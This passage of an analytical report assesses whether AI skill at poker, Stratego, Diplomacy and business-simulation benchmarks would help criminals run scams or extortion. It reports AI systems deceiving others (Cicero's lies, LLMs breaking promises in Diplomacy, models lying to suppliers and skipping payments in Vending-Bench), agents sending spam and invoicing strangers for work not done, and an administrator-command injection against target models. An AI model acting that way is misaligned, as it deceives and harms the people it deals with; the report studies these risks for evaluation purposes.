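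Each program is superhuman at one game, or at a few after separate training for each. Unlike Meta's Cicero, none of them communicates with its opponent in language.

### Who could build one

Systems like these have become much cheaper to train. Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 to train at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash, a weaker player, would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at the same prices.

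| Program | Computing used before play | Computing used during play |
|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | about 15 million processor-core hours | 1,400 processor cores |
| Pluribus (2019) | 12,400 processor-core hours, about $144 | 28 processor cores |
| Obscuro | none for its search; it borrows the evaluation of positions from a free chess program | an ordinary consumer computer |
| Ataraxos | 16 GPUs for a week and 4 for four days, under $8,000 | about a second per move on one GPU |
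| Generals.io program | 4 GPUs for a week | a laptop without a GPU |

These costs cover only the final, successful run. Straka and colleagues used 672 GPU-hours to train the program they entered on the ladder, but about 3,550 including their other reported experiments. Skilled people probably cost more than computing, although some of their work is now free to copy because the code for Ataraxos and the Generals.io program is public. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code for Pluribus because people play poker for money, and the researchers judged that the risk of releasing it outweighed the benefit.

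So computing costs would not stop a well-funded scam syndicate from training a program of this kind. A bigger obstacle is the lack of a simulator. All the self-play programs learned from a fast and accurate simulation of their game, which let Ataraxos play 163 million games in training, and no one has such a simulation of a conversation with a victim.

### Unbeatable play and exploitative play

An equilibrium strategy protects a player against the toughest opponent she could face, but it isn't designed to take as much as possible from her actual opponent. In the bluffing game, a bettor who bluffs with half of her weak hands takes $0.75 on average whatever her opponent does.

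Suppose he folds 70% of the time instead of 50%. If she notices and bluffs with every weak hand, her average rises to $0.85. If he folds 90% of the time, it rises to $0.95. But this strategy makes her exploitable, because he could start calling every bet and cut her average to $0.50. A strategy's exploitability is how much more a perfectly prepared opponent could win against it than against an equilibrium strategy.

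Libratus, Pluribus and Ataraxos were all designed to be hard to exploit, and did little or nothing to exploit particular opponents. They beat experts because these games are so complicated that even experts make mistakes, and sound play gains from mistakes without identifying who tends to make them. Ataraxos treated all its opponents alike, including those who seemed to do just what it needed.

A fraudster is more like the bettor with a timid opponent. He wants to know how a particular victim will respond to pressure, and most victims never deal with him often enough to learn his habits. Being unpredictable matters more to an extortion group that deals repeatedly with professional negotiators, because if the group always cut its price after a week, negotiators would learn to wait.

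Exploiting a particular person requires evidence about that person, and detecting a small weakness requires a lot. Suppose the bettor wants an 80% chance of spotting a timid opponent and accepts a 5% risk of mistaking a balanced one for timid. She needs to see a timid opponent's response to about 40 bets if he folds 70% of the time, but about 600 if he folds 55% of the time. In the second case, exploiting him would earn her only an extra 2.5 cents a hand.

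Real poker is harder still, because a player who folds doesn't show his cards. Ten folds in a row could mean he is timid or had ten bad hands. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) argues that existing methods fail to model opponents accurately even in small two-player games, and even when the opponent never changes strategy.

Recent experiments have made some progress, mostly in Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker with a six-card deck. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a neural network to recognise an opponent's habits and adjust to them. They tested it on 12 artificial opponents with faults such as calling too often or raising recklessly. On average, it won 0.106 big blinds a hand more than an equilibrium strategy against the same opponents. About two-thirds of the total gain came from one extremely reckless opponent. The network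 did worse than the equilibrium strategy against the three opponents with the mildest faults, though not always by a clear margin, and slightly worse against an opponent with no faults.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, studied how quickly a program should act on habits it appears to have found in an opponent's play. Half of their 24 artificial opponents at Leduc made small errors spread over many decisions. A cautious method, which waited for firm proof before changing its strategy, never changed it against any of those 12 in the main test. A bolder method, which switched fully to exploiting each habit it detected, lost heavily to one of them. Li and Huang's own method shifts only part of the way towards exploitation. Before using a new strategy, it calculates the most that any opponent could win against it, which can be done exactly in a game this small,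 and rejects the strategy if that amount exceeds a set limit. Across all 24 opponents, this method gained about six times as much as the cautious one and stayed within the limit.

Against one opponent with widespread faults, a half-way strategy, which exploited those faults only partially, captured 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the exposure. Similarly, a fraudster who slightly adjusts a standard approach for each victim might get much of the benefit of tailoring without fully understanding the victim.

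A fraudster may not need to model individuals if people in general share a weakness. If most opponents in the bluffing game fold 70% of the time, the bettor can bluff with every weak hand from the first deal, without knowing anything about the particular opponent. An organisation with records of thousands of victims could learn such tendencies far more easily than it could learn one person's habits from one conversation. However, the opponents in these experiments were all programs with fixed habits, whereas a person may grow more suspicious with every request.

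## What happens when the game includes negotiation and lying

A player can win at poker without talking, but a fraudster usually has to talk to his victim, because his plan works only if the victim believes him and does as he asks. Of the games AI researchers have studied closely, Diplomacy is the most like fraud in this way.

Seven players each control one European power just before the First World War and compete for the map's 34 supply centres, which work as points. Whoever controls more than half of them wins. The game has no dice, and the powers start out fairly equal, so a player usually needs help to gain ground. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, and players spend much of their talks arranging this support, but their promises aren't binding.

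In Diplomacy, England might offer to support a German move into Sweden. Germany has to decide whether to trust the offer before seeing England's orders. England would gain more from a betrayal once Germany has left its coast undefended, but if England waits too long, Germany may strike first. A romance-baiting scammer also has to build trust and then judge when to exploit it. Unlike the scammer's victims, though, Diplomacy players expect their opponents to lie.

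### How Cicero planned and talked

Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy by combining a language model with a separate planning program. Meta built it from records of 125,261 online games between people, about 40,000 of which included messages (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022).

They needed the human records because self-play alone works badly in a game of alliances. A program that learns by playing only against copies of itself can pick up habits that no human ally would understand. An earlier self-play program was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but it did poorly against several people at once, even in games without messages.

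On each turn, Cicero went through five steps:

1. It predicted what every other player would do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chose the best reply to those predictions, with a slight preference for moves that fitted what it had already said.
3. It chose what to ask for. Out of the moves another player might plausibly agree to, it picked the one that would help Cicero most.
4. Its language model wrote a message to fit both players' intended moves.
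5. Filters blocked bad messages.

Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message.

In the first step, it had to allow for people who play neither perfectly nor at random. The planning program assumed that each player tries to maximise

value of the move − λ × distance from usual human play,

where λ (lambda) sets how much habit counts. This amounts to giving each move a weight equal to how often people make it, multiplied by *e*<sup>value/λ</sup>. Suppose people in a certain position attack 20% of the time, and attacking is worth one point more than holding back. If λ is 5, the predicted chance of an attack is 23%, close to habit. If λ is 1, it rises to 40%, and if λ is 0.25, to 93%. Cicero used a range of values, since some players are more calculating than others.

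Because conversations are private, Cicero also had to account for who knew what. When it arranged an attack with an ally, it predicted the target's moves as if the target hadn't heard about the plan.

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of how a reply could change Cicero's plan. Cicero, playing France, had offered England a truce. When England agreed without conditions, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its own forces. When England answered with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack and struck first. In a third version, England agreed on the condition that Cicero move its armies out of two exposed territories. Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept the armies where they were, because moving them would have left it too vulnerable.

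The team tied messages to moves by labelling each message in the human games with the moves it implied and training the language model on the pairs. Experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a model that saw neither the plan nor the board. The filters then removed nonsense and messages that contradicted the plan. One filter predicted how the other players would respond to a draft and blocked it if their response would hurt Cicero, for example because the message gave away an attack. Experts preferred messages that passed this filter over blocked ones 62% of the time, a modest improvement on chance.

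Cicero modeled only how a message would affect the current turn. It could not plan how a conversation might strengthen or damage a relationship over the rest of the game, which is the kind of planning a romance-baiting scam needs most.

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. It averaged 25.8% of the points available, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. This was strong but not clearly superhuman play. Meta hadn't told players which games included an AI, and none of their in-game messages showed that they suspected one. Each negotiation lasted only five minutes, which probably helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

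### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues said they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Its messages reflected the move it planned to make at the time, and the team labelled the training messages with a model trained on conversations they judged truthful.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, reviewed the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would help if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, it told Germany. They also describe a non-aggression agreement with Russia that Cicero broke. When the human player asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told another player it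 had been on the phone to its girlfriend.

The design explains some of the broken promises. Cicero kept recalculating its plan and little held it to earlier plans, so a promise could be true when Cicero made it and false a few minutes later. Park and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had agreed to the attack before it reassured England.

But an AI can send a false message without planning to deceive. Cicero's planner planned only moves, so the girlfriend story almost certainly came from the language model imitating how people chat. The promise to England may have had the same source, since human players write such promises when they are about to betray someone. The filter would then have let it through if it didn't hurt Cicero's position. England loses the North Sea whether or not the deception was deliberate, but only deliberate deception would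 be evidence that the AI could plan a fraud.

Park and colleagues chose striking examples, which can't show how often Cicero misled people. A later experiment gives some figures.

### Did Cicero win through its moves or its talk?

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero. The players knew that some of their opponents were AI. They entered their intended moves before each round of negotiation, so the researchers could see whether the conversation changed their plans. They also marked their own lies and the incoming messages they thought were lies.

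Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. The final positions are better evidence of its skill. Whichever power it played, Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did. The gap was widest as Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and narrowest as Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

Its talk was less successful. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move they hadn't planned.

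| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages that broke a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. Distrust of AI may explain part of the gap, because players got better at recognising Cicero as the game went on. They also suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, although Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did.

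The figures for broken commitments are rough. About half the cases the researchers' software flagged were false alarms, and it missed roughly three in ten real ones. It checked only promises about particular moves, so it couldn't detect a fake alliance. Cicero probably broke specific promises less often than people did, but it may still have misled them about whose side it was on.

Suspicion didn't protect the human players much. They told one another 45 deliberate lies, and the recipients spotted five.

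To isolate the effect of messages, Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent ordinary messages, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games, depending on the game. The most useful kind of message added just 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

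Cicero therefore seems to have won mainly through its moves. The 180 games can't show that talk is worthless, since copies of Cicero rarely persuaded each other.

Talk may matter more in games between people. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from human games. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that year. The link was strongest for discussing specific moves (a correlation of 0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20), and weaker for compliments (0.15). These correlations are weak, and the causation may partly run the other way, because a player who is doing well has more allies to write to.

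### What happened when Cicero gave advice

A criminal is more likely to ask an AI for advice than to let it run the whole operation. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) tested such advice in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* by turning Cicero into an adviser for human Diplomacy players. Their experiment measures fairly directly how much AI planning helps a person.

Gu and colleagues ran 12 games with 41 players. Some were veterans, and others had never played and barely knew the rules. Copies of Cicero filled the other seats. On every turn, the software randomly gave each player suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Players could ignore the suggestions. The researchers then estimated how each kind of advice affected the number of supply centres a player gained or lost that turn, after allowing for the player's experience, the power they controlled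 and the stage of the game.

- Players did best when they received both moves and messages.
- Moves alone helped slightly.
- Having no advice was a slight disadvantage, of about 0.05 supply centres a turn.
- Messages alone went with worse results.

Novices gained the most. With advice, they played at about the level of veterans and sometimes beat them. Three or four of the seven players are usually knocked out before the end, and beginners are normally among the first. In the five games where novices received both kinds of advice, a novice was knocked out in one, and in the other four the novices finished with more supply centres than they started with.

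But the average effect was small. A disadvantage of 0.05 supply centres a turn adds up to about 0.7 over a typical 14-turn game. Cicero itself won 8 of the 12 games, so people with its advice still mostly lost to it.

One reason is that players followed little of the advice. Novices accepted 33% of the suggested sets of moves and 6% of the suggested messages, while veterans accepted 6% and 3%. Gu and colleagues think players also benefited from reading suggestions they didn't follow. If so, the experiment may understate the value of advice, because something a player learned on one turn could help on a later turn without advice.

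The suggested messages often didn't fit what the player was trying to do. In one game, a player controlling Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. When Russia asked about the attack, the software suggested replies that deflected the question. The player ignored them, asked Turkey for military support, and kept Warsaw. Players found the suggested messages useful for quick, simple exchanges but poor for complicated ones. They also said the move advice could be short-sighted when it depended on how allies would work together.

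Twelve games are too few for precise estimates, and the study had no separate group of novices who played whole games without help. Gu and colleagues also compared Cicero's advice with no advice at all, which is a low baseline. A novice with a good strategy guide might have closed some of the gap with the veterans without AI.

People can also learn from an AI without asking it for advice. Diplodocus, a Meta program for the version of Diplomacy without messages, often played Germany, traditionally a land power, as a naval one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert who helped develop Cicero, borrowed some of its ideas and matched its results for a long time in one tournament. But he still avoids its full German opening because it commits him so heavily to a single alliance.

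### Language models with no special training

Cicero could play only Diplomacy, and building it took a specialist team and a large set of human games. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) noted that even a rule change would require retraining it. They tried to get a general language model to plan instead by showing it worked examples of how to reason about another player's choices. In 35 very simple games, where two players each choose between two actions at the same time, the model picked the best action 10 times without help and all 35 times with the worked examples.

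Two years later, general models could play the full game of Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that describes the board in text, so that any language model can play without extra training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small open-weight model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score. But between 6% and 14% of the models' orders broke the rules, and none of the models played against people, so we can't tell from these results whether any had caught up with Cicero.

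How well a model played also depended on its instructions. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote them to encourage attacks, one small model won 9 games out of 10, up from 3. A test that uses plain instructions may therefore underestimate what a model can do for a user who refines them.

In a sample of eight games per model, the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate and Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, had the highest. The models usually kept promises to stay neutral, but broke at least 60% of their promises to join an attack or support an ally. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models sense which promises would put them at a disadvantage. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, because the models often got support orders wrong, and a failed attempt to help looks much like a betrayal.

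Negotiation didn't always help the stronger planner. o3 clearly outscored Kimi K2 when players couldn't send messages, but the gap almost disappeared when they could, perhaps because o3 became less likely to attack its allies. In a separate test, models had to win over hostile players. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, but the targets were all copies of one small model, which may be much easier to fool than a person.

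*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that a specialised program based on regret minimisation beat every language model it faced in two simple versions of poker. However, GPT-4o beat two of three weaker programs, so a model that plays far from perfectly can still profit from an opponent's mistakes. GPT-4o and o4-mini, the strongest models in that comparison, are now old.

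*PokerSkill* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and two versions of Claude Opus at no-limit hold'em and concluded that such models can play at expert level without special training. The models did have a library of written poker advice, from which software picked out the relevant parts for each decision. A criminal group could give a model the group's playbooks in the same way. But at about $0.30 a hand, 5,000 hands with GPT-5.5 cost $1,500, roughly ten times the computing bill for training Pluribus.

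Ranking the general models against one another is harder. In *Poker Arena* (2026), Claude won the most chips over 50 tournaments but ranked fifth of seven on the average of nine measures of skill. The tournaments totaled only 1,000 hands, far fewer than Libratus's match, and had no human players.

Social deduction games test lying more directly. In Werewolf and Among Us, a few players have a secret role and must convince the others that they are innocent. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which models that reason before answering deceived others well but were worse at noticing when others deceived them. This weakness might not matter much while a fraudster is telling his story, but it would matter when he has to judge whether a victim is sincere, stalling or working with the police.

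Researchers have also built bargaining tests, such as *TradeWar* (2026), in which language models negotiate over trade in a simplified setting. *TradeWar* warns that methods for improving strategic persuasion or bargaining could be misused in high-stakes negotiations.

### Threats in simulated crises

A simulation of nuclear crises comes closer to coercion. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

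The models differed in how they used mismatches between what they announced and what they did. Claude's mild actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but its more serious actions usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents never adjusted to this pattern, although they could see the record of earlier turns.

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn. Its opponent, Gemini, expected a conventional attack, having noticed that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had built this reputation on purpose.

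There were few games of each kind, and those with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the only reason for the change. The set-up also encouraged bluffing, because the models gave their announcement and their action separately. But a model that seems harmless in one version of a test may behave very differently in another.

Threats mostly failed. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side backed down to a lower level of force only 25% of the time, and more often it escalated. The few successes involved a model that had already shown it would act on its threats, which an established extortion group can also show.

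AI-planned threats could still work against people, even though they failed in these games. No model made even a minimal concession in any of the 21 games, however badly it was losing, whereas extortion works because some victims do give in.

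## Whether skill at games carries over to campaigns against people

Skill at games could carry over to crime in two ways. An offender could train a specialised program on fraud, much as researchers trained Ataraxos on Stratego, or use a general language model and rely on the planning ability it already shows in other work. A specialised program needs conditions that exist in games but mostly not in fraud.

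### What game-playing programs rely on

Ataraxos trained on Stratego, whose rules never change, so what it learned early in training stayed true. Fraud has no fixed rules, and a plan that works can fail within months if a bank starts delaying payments to new recipients or a news report teaches people to recognise the story. A general language model handles such changes better than a program like Cicero, because its user can tell it what has changed.

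Game programs also practise in a perfect copy of the game. Sokota and colleagues' Stratego simulator runs through millions of positions a second. Because Ataraxos plays both sides, its training records include the opponent's hidden pieces, and a network can learn from them to guess what an opponent is hiding. An offender's records show what a victim did, but seldom what she was thinking, and never how she would have responded to a different message. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim about practical uses to problems for which someone can build "fast, accurate simulators". In fraud, the obvious substitute for such a simulator is a language model that plays the victim.

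An AI can practice in a simulator with almost no penalty for failure. Duffy and colleagues, for example, replayed single moments of a Diplomacy game 30 to 120 times to compare different approaches. An offender meets each victim once, and a failed attempt takes time and may leave evidence. He can't replay the moment, so he has to test a different approach on a similar person. Even the fake dating apps, which reached 25,000 people in two weeks, provided only about 0.015% as many encounters as the 163 million games Ataraxos trained on.

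A game ends with a clear score. A fraudster knows who paid, but he can't easily tell which of several hundred messages made the difference. People who don't pay may be poor, suspicious or bored, and a victim's bank may reverse a payment the next day if she calls. Replies and small payments are earlier signs of progress, but they can mislead him because the people who reply most eagerly don't always pay.

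Finally, games limit what players can do. In the bluffing game, the bettor can only check or bet. Diplomacy allows many more moves, so Duffy and colleagues' software lists every legal order for the model, and even then models sometimes broke the rules. A playbook can reduce an offender's own choices to a few options, but it doesn't limit what the victim can do, and nobody can list everything she might do, such as calling her daughter.

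### Why short scams are more like games

These differences matter more for some crimes than for others.

| | Rental-deposit scam | Romance-baiting scam | Extortion of one large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the offender knows the result | hours or days | weeks or months | days or weeks |
| Attempts to learn from | thousands, if he automates | fewer, because each takes so long | one, or a few dozen a year |
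| Decisions that affect the result | few | many, each depending on earlier ones | few, with very high stakes |
| Who else may get involved | a friend or the bank | family, friends and banks | lawyers, insurers, hired negotiators and police |

The more attempts a swindler makes, the sooner he can tell whether a new approach works better. Suppose the rental swindler, who gets payment from 5% of his enquirers, wants to know whether a different approach would raise this to 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, he has to try each approach on about 2,200 people. This takes just over two weeks at 2,000 enquiries a week, but more than two years at 40 a week.

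An extortion group that attacks 30 companies a year would need about 650 victims, and so more than 20 years, to learn whether a new approach raises the share that pay from 25% to 35%. Skilled negotiators instead reason from a handful of cases and from what they know about people, and a language model advising such a group would have to do the same.

But the crimes that give quick feedback, as games do, may also be the ones where better planning adds least. A rental scam involves so few decisions that an offender could probably find most of the available improvement by trial and error, without AI. A romance-baiting scam leaves far more room for better planning, but its results arrive weeks later and depend on hundreds of earlier choices, which makes it harder to learn what worked.

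### Practising on simulated people

A simulated victim would let an offender practise a long deception quickly and in private. Whether the practice helped would depend on how closely the simulation matched real people, and the behaviour of a large group is easier to simulate accurately than that of one person.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of vending-machine customers built from six months of sales records. In an eight-week test, its estimate of total sales was within 0.7% of the actual figure. For single machines in single weeks, its errors added up to 47% of sales, only somewhat better than the 56% from assuming that sales would match the average of the previous four weeks. The simulator used statistics rather than a language model, and buying a drink is a much simpler decision than trusting a stranger. Still, errors about individuals tend to cancel out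 in a total, whatever the method. A simulator that was right only on average could therefore be useful to an offender with thousands of victims, but not to one working on a single rich victim.

Even an accurate average may not be enough. Shi and colleagues assumed how customers would react to price changes and didn't check that assumption against real sales. An agent that experiments with prices in their simulator is partly learning the assumption. Someone who practised on a simulated victim would similarly be learning how the simulation responds to pressure, which may differ from how a real person responds.

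Language models also have weaknesses that people don't share. In Duffy and colleagues' test of persuasion, which used models as targets, a message posing as an administrator's command worked about as often as the best form of persuasion and shifted the targets' attitudes more than twice as far. Few people would fall for the same trick. An AI that trained against such targets might perfect tactics that fail on humans.

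In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw something similar when they trained a small language model on games against another language model that stayed fixed. The trained model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning on other tasks improved less than when it trained against copies of itself. They concluded that it had mainly learned to exploit that one opponent. Training against many different simulated people would reduce this risk, but only if they differed in the ways real people do.

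### Whether practice at games improves other reasoning

If training on games improved a model's planning in general, a developer could train a model on harmless games and unintentionally make it better at planning fraud.

Liu and colleagues trained language models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game against copies of themselves, then tested them on eight sets of problems, mostly in maths and science. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although its game training had included no such problems. It gained about half as much when it was instead trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

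Some of what models learn from games carries over, but a model that already had training in reasoning gained only 1.4 points, from 60.4% to 61.8%. The leading models of 2026 have had far more of that training, so training on tic-tac-toe may improve them little.

Some habits also carried over from games to maths better than others. Late in training, the models worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. They calculated expected values, as a poker player does before calling a bet, in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions. Many maths problems don't call for that calculation, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the habit failed to carry over.

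The result most relevant to fraud comes from Truth and Deception, a game that Liu and colleagues kept out of the training. In tests that involved no people, the small model won 49.6% of games against a fixed opponent before training and 84.0% after training on all three games. A copy trained only on tic-tac-toe won 79.9%, and a version trained to follow instructions, with no practice at these games, won 75.5%. So most of the improvement probably came from something more general than practice at bluffing and bargaining, such as understanding the task.

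### How agents perform at long commercial tasks

Running a business is more like a criminal campaign than playing poker is. In both business and crime, the other side bargains, results arrive late, and early mistakes limit later choices.

In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model ran a simulated vending machine. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the model wrongly believed that a delivery had arrived. Because of this error, it failed to stock the machine, decided to close the business, and reported the daily fees as unauthorised charges when they continued.

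Newer models rarely collapse like this. *Vending-Bench 2*, by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Some suppliers try to overcharge it or change the terms, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra, the leading model in September 2026, finished with an average of $15,515. Epoch AI's summary of the test, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The estimate isn't an actual player's score, but it suggests that the best models were still missing most of the available profit.

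Several models lied to get better prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had reasoned about making one up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 asked its supplier for a discount and didn't get it. It then told a rival supplier it was already paying the discounted prices, and the rival matched them. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old supplier's price list. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes an earlier Claude model that invented supplier bids and broke agreements with rival agents.

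Unlike Cicero's story about its girlfriend, these lies served a commercial goal, and the lie about the refused discount used information from an earlier negotiation. They are better evidence of planned deception than anything in Cicero's transcripts. But each lie was a single tactic, and lying wasn't associated with higher scores overall. GPT-6 Astra made the most money and, according to Andon Labs, never lied, while Opus 5.5 averaged only $9,235.

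Models may also act less ethically when they believe no real people are involved. A slide in an Andon Labs talk published by AI Engineer (2026) shows Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. These tests may therefore overstate how readily a model would deceive real people without being asked, though an offender could still ask it to.

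The agents also struggled to improve with experience. Shi and colleagues had each of five models run a network of 20 simulated vending machines three times, for 180 days each time. All 15 runs made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than a simple program that followed textbook rules for managing stock. In 13 of the 15 runs, growth was slower late in the run than early on, despite months of feedback. Conditions in the simulation also changed over time, so the slowdown doesn't prove the models failed to learn, but some of their mistakes suggest it. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units of a product than it had, corrected itself, and made the same mistake five days later. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that wasn't selling when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse.

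Models have struggled even more with real customers. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models thought up and ran 15 small businesses, each with $1,000. All 15 lost money over 77 hours, and together they made 12 sales (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of those sales, turning 1.7% of clicks on its adverts into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, mainly because it spent very little. Three days is a short time to start a business, and the rules banned contacting strangers, which is how many scams begin.

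An experiment without that ban came closer to fraud. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a start-up's account of its own test, describes seven agents that each had $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 spam emails in 72 hours. After email providers blocked one of them, it switched to billing strangers for work it hadn't done. The agents invoiced $12,431 in total and earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, so we don't know whether anyone would have paid. But billing strangers at random takes very little planning, and the agent had lost the email accounts it depended on by sending spam.

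### How far the skill is likely to carry over

The best reason to expect skill at games to carry over is that general models no longer need game algorithms to plan. The best score on *Vending-Bench 2*, a test of running a simulated vending machine business, has risen by roughly $800 a month without a regret-minimising program built for the task. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. A model that can plan a week's work for a client may not need a simulator to plan a fraud, because it can draw on general knowledge about people.

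An offender can also tolerate a lot of failure. The rental swindler makes a living even though 19 out of 20 people who enquire don't pay. The agent doesn't have to run the whole campaign reliably, because a person can supervise it and correct its worst mistakes.

However, errors build up over a long campaign. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 10-step task without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it will finish the 100-step task with no unrepaired mistakes about 90% of the time. But many mistakes in a deception can't be repaired. A freelancer who sends the wrong file can apologise and send another, but a scammer who forgets what he said about his family may lose the victim for good. If she doesn't tell him why she left, he may learn nothing from the mistake. If she goes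 to her bank or the police, he may also lose accounts he was using for other victims.

The Remote Labor Index is also a poor match for fraud because a freelance client wants the project to succeed and explains what is needed, while a victim would stop the fraud if she understood it.

On balance, AI victories at poker or Stratego are weak evidence of what AI could add to fraud and coercion, and progress in general models is much better evidence. That progress seems most likely to help with short, frequent scams, where an offender can quickly see what works and correct the model. It is least likely to give an extortionist a decisive advantage over a large company with professional advisers. Long deceptions fall between the two, and the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is a good reason not to assume that agents have stopped improving.

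### A checklist for game results

These questions help in judging whether a particular game result is evidence about a particular crime:

1. Does the game test a decision that the crime turns on, such as whom to pursue or when to ask for money?
2. Did the AI play against people, and were they about as wary as a victim would be?
3. Did it win through a skill that the crime also rewards?
4. Could an offender supply what the AI learned from, such as a simulator or a large number of quick, clear results?
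5. Were its opponents as free as a victim to leave, ask for advice or call the police?
6. Can offenders get this system, or a general model with the same skill?
7. Would it do better than the methods they already use?

The result is irrelevant to the crime if the answer to the first question is no, and it is weaker evidence if the answer to any of the others is no.

Cicero's success at Diplomacy may be evidence about how well AI could carry out romance-baiting scams. The game tests when to trust and when to betray, although Cicero never planned a conversation beyond the current turn. Its opponents were real people who expected lies, so they were probably warier than most scam victims.

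The third question raises the strongest doubt about whether Cicero's skill would carry over to fraud. Cicero won mainly because of its moves on the board, while a romance scammer works almost entirely through conversation. Cicero also learned from human games, and a scammer has no equivalent data, although a large syndicate might have extensive chat records. Scam victims can go to the police, an option with no counterpart in Diplomacy. Cicero itself plays only Diplomacy, and a syndicate would have to compare it with specialists who already run scams every day.

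Cicero's result is therefore very weak evidence about romance-baiting. A general model that persuaded real people to make costly decisions over several weeks would be a much more serious warning, even if it played Diplomacy very badly.

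## Testing how much AI helps someone plan a fraud

Results from games and simulated businesses are indirect evidence about fraud. Researchers can also ask models for help with a fraud and judge the responses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this on a large scale in an evaluation it published in February 2026.

### The AI Security Institute's evaluation

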